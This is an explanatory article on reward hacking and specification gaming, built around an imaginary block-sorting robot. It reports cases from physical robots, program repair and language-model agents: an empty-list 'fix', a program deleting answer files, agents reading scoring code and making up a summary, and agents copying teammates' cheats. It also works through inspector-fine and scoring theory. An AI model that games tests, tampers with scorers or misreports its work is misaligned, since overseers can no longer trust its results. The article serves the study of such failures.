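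This arrangement is safer than ordinary reward shaping because the side rewards never count towards the main score. Popov and colleagues added the grasping reward to the same total as the stacking reward, so a policy could collect reward for grasping without ever stacking anything. With the rewards kept separate, a policy that moves the red patch without lifting the block gets no reward on the main task. In ball-in-a-cup, the main reward came from a separate motion-tracking system that the researchers used only to detect catches.

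### Physical machines in the two main collections

Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published her list in April 2018 with 30 examples. Anyone can suggest a case through an online form, and she checks that it is a clear hack and not just a surprising solution. Most entries have a sentence or two, a link to the source and sometimes a video.

*AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, tells fewer stories at greater length. Its 26 anecdotes come from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, with first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Some are successes, such as the famous move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI system will manipulate or coerce people.

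Krakovna co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and at least five cases appear in both collections, including the hand in front of the ball. The abstract of the newer collection lists that case among "physical manipulation tasks", but the hand was simulated.

A few of the other cases involved physical machines. The closest to a robot gaming its own sensors is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in Krakovna's list. Its owner connected it to a neural network that earned reward for speed and lost reward when the bumper sensors registered a hit. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back, so it could hit furniture without losing reward. The source is a single social media post under the name Custard Smingleigh, so the case is much less well documented than the flipped block.

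A better-documented case involves a circuit instead of a robot. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to configure a physical circuit board as an oscillator with a steady signal that repeated 25,000 times a second. The best circuits scored almost perfectly, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that the output's frequency fluctuated rapidly. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the board had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds at a time, and the signals were steady enough over that period to pass.

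In other hardware cases, the reading was accurate but the designer had left something out of the specification. A small Lego robot was supposed to follow a track round a curve and earned reward for staying on the track. According to Krakovna's list, it learned to shuffle backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. Dharna and colleagues also describe a controller for an experimental fusion reactor. The controller kept the hot gas, or plasma, stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

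There appears to be no record of a physical sorting robot changing a reading instead of sorting. The only sorting entry in Krakovna's list is about a program that sorts lists. The ZenRobotics team warned of such behaviour but did not observe it. The nearest manipulation case may be a 2019 example in Krakovna's list, in which a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. When the robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, an image classifier gave a 100 percent chance of success, although the object was not on the marker. It is unclear from the entry whether the robot was physical or simulated.

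### How much a collection of cases can prove

The flipped block is a well-documented case, and it is enough on its own to show that a learning system can produce a good reading without the intended result. The cases come from different laboratories and learning methods, including an evolutionary algorithm working on real circuitry, so a quirk of one algorithm or one team's carelessness can't explain them all.

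These cases don't show how often robots change the measured quantity instead of doing the task. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents in each experimental condition but don't report how many flipped the block. Both collections gather strange behaviour and leave out runs in which an arm stacked its blocks as intended, so three cases in a hundred training runs would look the same there as three in a million.

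Dharna and colleagues nonetheless write that their anecdotes demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". Anecdotes chosen for being surprising can't establish that. The claim may well be true, though, and the views of researchers with long experience of training these systems are worth taking seriously.

Reported cases are also biased towards failures that are easy to spot. An upside-down block looks wrong to anyone who watches the video. A policy that hides one blue block in fifty under a red one might look fine, and its score would be high. One team quoted by Dharna and colleagues saw its agents' rewards rising in the video game StarCraft II and thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and did the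 fighting.

The lack of reports about sorting robots is only weak evidence that they don't change the measured quantity instead of doing the task. Many of them never train on a score. A company whose robot did game its score might not notice, and would have little reason to publish it if it did notice.

A loophole can also go undiscovered for years until a better learner finds it. In the video game NetHack, one task requires an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in a dungeon. Earlier methods often failed to reach her. A new agent surprised its makers when it was recorded as succeeding 40 percent of the time. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the program would record a success. Dharna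 and colleagues report that earlier algorithms tested on the game had not found this trick.

To find out how often sorting robots change the measured quantity instead of doing the task, researchers would need to plan an experiment and count every run, as in the one with loopholes planted in text games. They could leave a loophole in a sorting task, such as a lid that hides misplaced blocks from the camera, and train many policies from different random starting points. After every run, they would have to open the bins and count the blocks by hand.

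## What has happened when programs were scored on sorting lists?

The clearest recorded case of a sorter meeting its specification without sorting anything is a program that was supposed to put lists of numbers in order. A set of tests, rather than a camera, checked its output.

### The repair that returned an empty list

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. It needs the faulty code and a set of tests. As Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, some of the tests trigger the bug, and others cover what the program must keep doing. GenProg makes many altered copies of the code and runs the tests on each one. It makes more new copies from those that pass more tests, and alters these in turn, until one passes every test.

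MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried using GenProg to repair a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that GenProg's fix made the program return an empty list every time. The tests counted an empty list as in order, so the broken program passed. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, had told the same story in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), where he gave the fix as "always output the empty set".

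A simple test for order compares each pair of neighbours in a list and fails the list if the number on the left is larger. The list [3, 1, 2] fails because 3 comes before 1, while [1, 2, 3] passes because both of its pairs are in order. An empty list or a list with one number also passes, because it has no pairs to compare.

The test correctly reported "passed", because the measured quantity, the order of the output, was faultless. The intended outcome was for every input number to appear in the output, smallest first. In the imaginary sorting cell, a score that only deducted points for blocks of the wrong colour would have the same flaw, because an empty bin would lose no points.

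### Which test closes the gap?

Weimer says that more tests produced a better repair, but doesn't list them. An obvious addition is a check on the output's length, which would rule out the empty list but wouldn't be enough. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3, 2], which contains 3 twice.

| Output | In order? | Same length? | Same distinct values? | Same elements, same counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
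| [1, 1, 1, 1] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3, 2] | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The output [1, 2, 2, 3] passes the first three checks, although the program has replaced a 3 with a 2. The last check catches this because it compares how often each number appears in the input and output. On its own, that check would pass a program that returned its input unchanged, but together with the order test, it leaves exactly one acceptable output for any list of numbers. Purity and recovery complement each other in a similar way.

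Even a perfect oracle, the programmer's term for a rule that judges a program's output, applies only to the lists tested. If the tests always use the same ten lists, a program could store the ten correct answers, return nothing for any other list, and still pass. Tests therefore need good inputs as well as a good oracle. Weimer treats these as separate problems. He lists many existing tools for generating inputs but sees more work to do on oracles, which have to capture what the program should do.

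### Deleted answers and programs that slept

GenProg also made an odd repair to a small web server, which had a bug that let attackers in through POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the five original tests covered the normal use of POST, and GenProg removed the feature altogether. Weimer says that adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the files when it ran. With no correct output to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

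Deleting the answer files was reward tampering, because the program removed one of the inputs to the score. A stricter comparison wouldn't have helped once the files were gone. The researchers needed to keep the answers somewhere the programs couldn't delete them, or at least to treat a missing file as a failure.

In a third case, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program does no computation, so these programs used almost no processor time but never finished their job. Measuring elapsed time would have exposed the problem, since it includes the time a program spends waiting.

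Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes could pass any given test. In one of his examples, a test checks only that a certain bad phrase doesn't appear in the output. A program that prints nothing will pass, just as the imaginary cleaning robot could earn its reward by closing its eyes.

Wrong repairs seem to have been common, though we can't calculate a failure rate from these stories. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that most of GenProg's patches on its standard set of 105 bugs were incorrect.

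### Test lists that evolved to expose mistakes

Long before GenProg, an experiment with sorting had shown how much the choice of input lists matters. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used simulated evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are out of order. For example, a network can sort any list of three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again.

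A sorting network can only swap numbers, so its output always contains the same elements as its input, each the same number of times. It could not have returned an empty list, as GenProg's program did, so Hillis only needed to test whether the output was in order.

Hillis wanted networks that sorted 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. Researchers had reduced the record from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the best known when he wrote. He scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so testing all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such lists is enough to prove that a 16-number network works. But Hillis was breeding 65,536 networks at a time, and testing each one on every list would have taken more than four billion runs per generation, so he used random samples of lists instead. After up to 5,000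 generations, the best network had 65 steps.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as a second population he called parasites, each consisting of 10 to 20 test lists. The networks and parasites shared a grid, and each network was tested on the parasite at its own location. The network's score depended on how well it sorted those lists, while the parasite got a point for every list the network sorted incorrectly. Parasites that exposed more mistakes left more offspring. With these evolving tests, the best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

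Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. One is that random tests soon became too easy, so nearly every network passed them and the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones. Suppose one network sorts every list and another fails on 1 list in 1,000. A random sample of 20 lists will miss the flaw about 98 percent of the time, and the two networks will get the same score. If a parasite includes a list that the second network fails on, that network will always score lower.

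The evolving tests also kept the population from settling on a mediocre design. When the tests were random samples, a fairly good network would spread until its relatives filled much of the grid, and improving it usually meant making it worse first. Once the tests evolved, parasites that exposed a flaw shared by thousands of networks earned points easily and multiplied. The common design's scores then fell, which gave rarer designs a chance to spread.

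The comparison between 65 and 61 steps is imperfect because both numbers are best results, not averages, and some of the runs with evolving tests lasted tens of thousands of generations. The extra time may explain part of the gain, but probably not much, since runs with a fixed standard tended to stop improving after a few hundred generations.

Hillis wanted small networks and wasn't studying cheating. Still, if a network sorts every list in the sample but fails on others, its high score is a false positive, and evolving the tests makes such a score hard to keep. Later researchers applied the idea to program repair in CASC, a system that evolves tests and programs together. Evolving the tests wouldn't have helped with the sorting program at Lincoln Laboratory as long as the rule checked only for order, because an empty list passes that rule whatever the input.

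### Language models that write code to pass tests

Language-model agents now write and repair software, and developers often train and evaluate them with automated tests. Unlike GenProg, an agent can sometimes read the scoring code and work out what will pass. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* measures how often models take such opportunities in eight settings, three of which the researchers class as coding.

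Two of the coding settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. The model gets three attempts and sees which tests it failed. The instructions also offer a special command for giving up if it notices a mistake. If the problem were to sort a list, the faulty test might demand that [3, 1, 2] become [1, 3, 2]. A program that sorts properly would fail that test, so the model could pass only by writing an exception for that one list. Submitting code that passes every test, including the wrong one, counts as gaming. Some models may have assumed that the test reflected what the user wanted, although the option to give up weakens that excuse.

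The third setting is closer to GenProg's empty list. A model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary.

Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it given further training. This training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, to improve the model's reasoning. Gaming rates were 32 to 170 percent higher after the training. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed in 10 percent of runs before the training would do so in about 13 to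 27 percent after it.

The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that training on code may have rewarded similar exploits. But they also point out that some earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so part of the increase probably comes from models becoming capable enough to cheat.

The study also tested whether more time to reason changed a model's behaviour. Extra reasoning might lead a model to reconsider if gaming were a reflex, or help it find more exploits if it planned them. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, which favours the planning explanation, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models also fit this explanation less clearly, because they gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.

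The models in that study are now several generations old. For current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. None of its published examples involves sorting. The test has 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The tracker's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

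Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Small differences mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But Claude Opus 5, the earlier version of that model, cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every new model cheat more than the last.

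Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Otherwise a developer could, even by accident, train a model to behave well only in those 25 scenarios, much as a program can store the answers to ten known lists. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that people and models don't reliably judge whether an agent cheated. The benchmark plants loopholes in coding tasks, as Roth and colleagues did in text games, so that a program can count how often agents exploit them.

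A model's cheating rate also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A program that GenProg rejects leaves no offspring, but later agents can still read a rejected cheat in a shared record.

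## Why can changing the reading be cheaper than sorting?

Making a program return an empty list takes less work than repairing its sorting code. When a blue block lies in the red bin, the arm in the imaginary sorting cell has a similar shortcut, because dropping something on the block is easier than carrying the block to the other bin.

### What each good reading costs

Suppose the program gives the arm 1 point for a correct reading, meaning a picture with no blue in the red bin, and subtracts points for the time and energy each attempt takes. The figures below are invented.

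| What the arm does with the stray block | Chance of a correct reading | Cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it to the blue bin | 80% | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Covers it with a red block | 95% | 0.1 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |

Carrying the stray takes longer and fails more often than covering it, because the arm has to grip the stray, lift it past the other blocks and release it over the blue bin. Covering the stray only requires the arm to drop a red block in roughly the right place. Even if carrying never failed, it would gain only 0.7.

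Increasing the reward for correct readings doesn't make carrying the better option. At 10 points per correct reading, carrying gains 7.7 points and covering gains 9.4, so covering's advantage grows from 0.35 to 1.7 points.

Real reward functions often don't penalize effort, but time can act as a penalty when rewards accrue at every step, as they did for Popov and colleagues' stacking arm.

Now suppose that someone occasionally looks under the top layer of blocks. If this inspector catches a covered block with probability p and fines the arm F points, covering gains 0.85 − pF on average. It stops paying once that falls below the 0.5 from carrying, which happens when:

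p × F > 0.35

The inspector has to catch more than 35 percent of covered blocks if the fine is 1, but only more than 7 percent if the fine is 5. This percentage, p, is the chance of catching any given covered block, not the share of bins inspected. An inspector who opens one bin in ten and notices six in ten of the covered blocks there has a p of 6 percent, which is too low even with a fine of 5.

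The condition is harder to meet if the inspector also fines carried blocks by mistake. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 0.35. With a fine of 5, catching 10 percent of covered blocks would no longer be enough if the inspector wrongly fined 4 percent of carried ones.

The threshold also depends on what else the arm can do. If its gripper is too weak to lift a block out of the bin, the alternative to covering is to do nothing and gain 0. Then p × F has to exceed 0.85, and a fine of 5 deters covering only if the inspector catches more than 17 percent of covered blocks.

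This may help explain why penalties reduce gaming gradually in practice. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes training language models with a flat penalty whenever a check detected gaming. Increasing the penalty cut one model's gaming rate on two sets of programming problems it had not trained on, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on the other. Problems differ in difficulty, and a penalty that deters gaming on an easy problem may be too small for one that the model can't solve. If the same penalty were enough for every problem, the rate should drop suddenly once the penalty reached that size.

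### When can the score alone make sorting pay?

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make an agent choose honest work. In their model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more readings. They note that the results are equivalent if each unit of effort instead reduces the agent's payoff. The evaluator sees only the readings and must use a rule under which higher readings never lower the score.

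The answer depends on a number they call the substitutability of the wanted action, written κ. It is the smallest total amount of effort, spread over any of the actions, that raises every reading at least as much as one unit of the wanted effort does. In symbols, if action k adds αₖᵢ to reading i for each unit of effort, and j is the wanted action:

κ = smallest y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ such that α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every reading i

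κ is never more than 1, because one unit of the wanted effort always matches itself. If it is below 1, the agent can get the same readings some other way and have effort left over to raise them further. No rule of this kind can then persuade an agent that maximises its score to put any effort into the wanted action. If κ equals 1, there is always some weighted sum of the readings for which the wanted action is a best choice.

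Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student who takes a test and hands in homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework only. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either score alone, but matching an hour of studying on both takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If the teacher weights the two equally, studying is the best use of time, because it adds 2 points per hour to the average grade while cheating or copying adds 1.5. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes, 24 on each, and no grading scheme would make studying the best use of time.

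In the sorting cell with only a camera, carrying a stray takes 0.3 units of effort and yields 0.8 correct readings on average. Covering yields the same 0.8 for about 0.084 units, so κ is about 0.28. Covering remains the better choice under any formula the engineers apply to the camera's reading, as long as the formula gives more reward for better readings.

A scale under the bin would give the recycler a second reading. Carrying the stray away corrects both readings, while covering it leaves the weight wrong. The arm could still fake the weight, perhaps by wedging something under the bin. Sorting can be made worthwhile for the arm if faking 0.8 correct scale readings takes at least 0.216 units of effort, because adding the 0.084 units for covering then brings the total to at least 0.3, the effort that carrying takes. The table assumes that faking takes 0.25 units and shows the arm's reward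 from 0.3 units of effort when there are plenty of strays.

| Action | Correct camera readings | Correct scale readings | Score with equal weights | Score with camera 0.2, scale 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries strays | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Covers strays | 2.85 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Fakes the weight | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

If a designer adds the scale and averages its reading with the camera's, the arm still does best by covering. Sorting does best only if the camera counts for between about 17 and 28 percent of the score.

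If faking the weight took only 0.1 units, κ would be about 0.61, and no weighting would work. Requiring both readings to be correct at once wouldn't help either, because the arm could fake both with less effort than carrying takes. But if only carrying can raise an inspector's hand count, κ is 1, and giving that count enough weight makes sorting worth the effort.

The size of the effort budget doesn't affect κ, so giving the arm more working hours won't stop it from gaming the readings, but making it better at carrying might. The model assumes, however, that the agent knows how every action affects the readings and always picks the best mix of actions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to agents that may not fully understand the scoring rule, which is closer to a robot's situation at the start of training.

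### Can a higher score mean a worse sort?

Effort plays no part in the definition of a hackable reward that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose. They compare the reward used in training, which they call the proxy, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that:

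proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

Each term is a policy's expected total reward. Switching from A to B would raise the score but make the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the score can never make the outcome worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. They prove that a proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is not hackable, because it never reverses the true ranking of two sets. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are truly worth twice as much.

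A proxy that ignores differences in value can also reward the less valuable choice. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives more points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. The same would happen to a sorter that earned a point per object while the customer paid by weight. With objects of 1, 1.5 and 3 kg, it would score more by sorting the two light ones, though the heavy one alone would be worth more to the customer.

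So far, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues also consider stochastic policies, which can take each action with any probability. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value.

In the cleaning example, a policy that cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 but a value of 0 under the safe proxy. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a value of 0.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, although its true value is half as large. More generally, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If two rewards weight those things differently, some small shift in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. This problem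 remains even among policies with near-maximum scores, or among nearly deterministic ones.

The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will make it. In the cleaning example, a learner that moved from the kitchen to half an attic would probably keep improving its score until it always cleaned the attic and the bedroom. The true value would then be at least 2, so the early loss would be temporary. The theorem also covers switches of no practical interest, because the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low score and a very good true outcome makes the pair hackable, even if training would never produce it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

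They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work should account for how likely training is to encounter each policy. They also mention an experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found that training exploited them in five.

For a sorting cell, the theorem mainly means that engineers can't expect a pixel formula to be safe against every possible policy. It doesn't show whether a particular formula will cause trouble, which depends on how much worse the exploiting policies are and how easily training finds them.

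### A weak correlation and a bypassed cause

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. People often apply it to several different ways a score can fail to match the true outcome. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate failures that need only selection from failures that involve changing a cause.

Their simplest model is:

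reading = true value + random error

Choosing the highest readings also favours picks whose readings are too high. Suppose the true purity of a robot's picks and the camera's errors both follow bell curves of the same width. A pick that reads 20 percentage points above average will then have a true purity only about 10 points above average. The ZenRobotics prototype probably had this problem when it chose the best of 2,000 possible grasps by predicted score. The chosen grasp's predicted score was likely too high, though the grasp would usually still be better than average.

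In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that selecting for the best reading can become harmful, not just useless, when very large errors are common enough. For example, an occasional reflection might make an empty bin look full of red blocks. The best of ten readings would probably come from a well-sorted bin, but the best of a million might come from an empty bin with a reflection.

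Selection can also push a system into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. In the imaginary cell, the number of red pixels rises with the number of red blocks as long as some of the bin floor is visible. Forty red blocks side by side would cover the floor and produce the maximum reading of 4,000 red pixels. After that, adding more red blocks would not change the reading, and neither would blue blocks hidden underneath.

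Covering a stray block goes further because the arm changes the picture directly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that is rewarded based on a metric and finds another cause of that metric that the designer ignored because it had never varied. They call this a cobra effect, after the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In the sorting cell, the picture depends on which blocks are in the bin and how they are layered. If the engineers tested the camera on bins with a single layer, the pictures would have matched the contents perfectly. That test couldn't show what would happen once the arm started changing the layers.

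Averaging ten photographs reduces random error and makes the highest readings more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct for a covered block, which looks the same in all ten. Selecting on a noisy reading usually still brings some real improvement, whereas an arm that changes the layering can reach a perfect reading without moving any stray blocks.

Training can turn the first kind of failure into the second when it reinforces attempts that covered a block by accident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses similar categories for language models. Its example of a misleading cause is answer length. Longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. According to the paper, its models probably weren't powerful enough to manipulate the score actively. Newer models have read scoring programs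 and made up answers to satisfy them.

### What training finds first

A policy can learn only from what it tries. Suppose that to carry a stray, the arm must grip it, lift it, swing to the blue bin and let go there, and that an untrained arm gets each step right one time in ten. It will complete all four steps about once in 10,000 attempts. If it drops a red block on the stray once in 100 attempts, then after 1,000 attempts it will have covered the stray about ten times, but there is only about a 10 percent chance that it will have carried it at all. By then, the training algorithm will already be strengthening the movements that led to covering.

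The costs in the first table also assume a skilled arm. If a beginner succeeds at carrying 2 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.3 per attempt, it loses an average of 0.28 points per attempt. If it succeeds at covering 30 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.1, it gains 0.2. With practice, it might eventually succeed at carrying 98 percent of the time at a cost of 0.1 and gain 0.88, more than it would gain from covering even at its best. But training would make the arm carry less often long before it became that skilled. The stacking arm that flipped its block probably got stuck in a similar way.

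Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested how much the scarcity of honest reward matters. They trained two small language models to solve programming problems and let them change the tests. Both models tried this immediately, but their code couldn't produce the answers that the altered tests required. They went back to solving problems honestly, with little success, and then returned to altering the tests, this time in a way that worked.

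Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update. Both models switched to successful gaming sooner when the limit was lower. The problems and the loophole stayed the same, so the experiment supports the idea that a shortage of reward from correct solutions causes the switch. However, the models only had to write different text to alter a test, while a robot would have to find the right physical movement.

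Agents that remember earlier attempts can also search for an exploit without further training. Roth and colleagues had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden file containing the answer. Those that cheated often needed several games to discover how, but once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. After the first success, the exploit is in the model's memory and takes almost no effort to repeat.

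Because training searches for behavior that scores well, a camera's error rate is a poor guide to the risk of gaming. Suppose a camera gives one point for each sort it passes, and it randomly passes 20 percent of bad sorts and fails 10 percent of good ones. A good sort earns 0.9 points on average and a bad one 0.2, so training still improves sorting, only more slowly. A camera that is wrong only when a red block covers a blue one may make fewer mistakes at first, but the arm can learn to cause them by covering blue blocks with red ones.

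*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in language models learning arithmetic. Moderate random errors in the checking program delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did more damage. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy with a correct checker. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the rewarded word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python".

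The two words had such different effects because the model learned different habits with them. It could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but with "python" it learned to write text that looked like code and then invent the output. Covering strays could similarly make a sorting robot worse at sorting if the movements it practised made careful carrying less likely.

### When gaming loses or never starts

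Sorting can gain more than changing the reading. If the two bins stood side by side and the arm could flick a stray across with 95 percent success at a penalty of 0.05, it would gain 0.9, compared with 0.85 for covering, so no inspector would be needed. Wu and Tang saw something similar when they switched to easier programming problems. One of their two models kept solving them honestly throughout training, although it could still have altered the tests. The other solved fewer problems and returned to gaming.

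The exploit also has to be worth using. In the arithmetic experiments, a word that earned the reward only half the time did not become common. A model that can learn to get most of its sums right has little to gain from such an unreliable trick.

Training can make an exploit rarer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, these wrong answers made up about 13 percent of the answers that earned a reward. Training reduced that share to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer worked for only one problem, but the share averaged 16 percent when the same wrong answer worked for all 64, although results varied widely between runs.

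Li and colleagues explain this by noting that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an answer rewarded on one problem but rejected on the other 63 becomes less likely overall. When they gave each problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared. The effect also depended on the size of the training steps. With larger steps, the wrong answer that worked everywhere became more common in all ten runs, and with still larger steps, even the answers that worked on only one problem did. This suggests that a sorting robot may lose a trick that works only with one oddly shaped block, but is more likely to keep laying red on blue, which works in every bin.

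Physical arrangement can also affect the outcome. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to stack a cube using scores from a visual reward model. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in one of three placements but did not increase in the other two, because an outcome becomes more common only when it scores higher than the competing alternatives.

Finally, the robot may be unable to perform the trick, just as Hillis's sorting networks couldn't return an empty list. The theorem about stochastic policies also doesn't apply to a robot limited to a finite set of behaviours. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, at least one useful proxy never ranks two of them in the wrong order. The designer still has to find that proxy and keep harmful behaviours out of the set. An arm with only two commands,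 "put this block in the red bin" and "put this block in the blue bin", can't hold a card over the lens. But if it can choose where in the bin to release a block, it can still cover a stray block with a red one.

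## When does training teach a robot to exploit its visual score?

The score in the imaginary sorting cell comes from a formula that someone wrote for that one task. Hand-written robot rewards are often task-specific in this way. Some track coloured pixels in part of a camera image, for example, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules fragile. To avoid writing a new formula for each task, many researchers now use a visual reward model, which is trained to return a score from camera images and a written instruction. But the model can misread the images, and training strengthens any behaviour that it wrongly scores as a success.

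### A nut that never reached the peg

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Its reward came from a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. After every step, the model output 1 if the task looked complete and 0 if it didn't. Over five training runs, the arm collected more and more reward but never got the nut onto the peg.

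The model often output 1 while the arm was still picking up the nut. On clips from three demonstrations, it output 1 for 5.3 percent of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg, and for only 0.6 percent of those in which it was. Stopping short of the peg was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a point as finishing.

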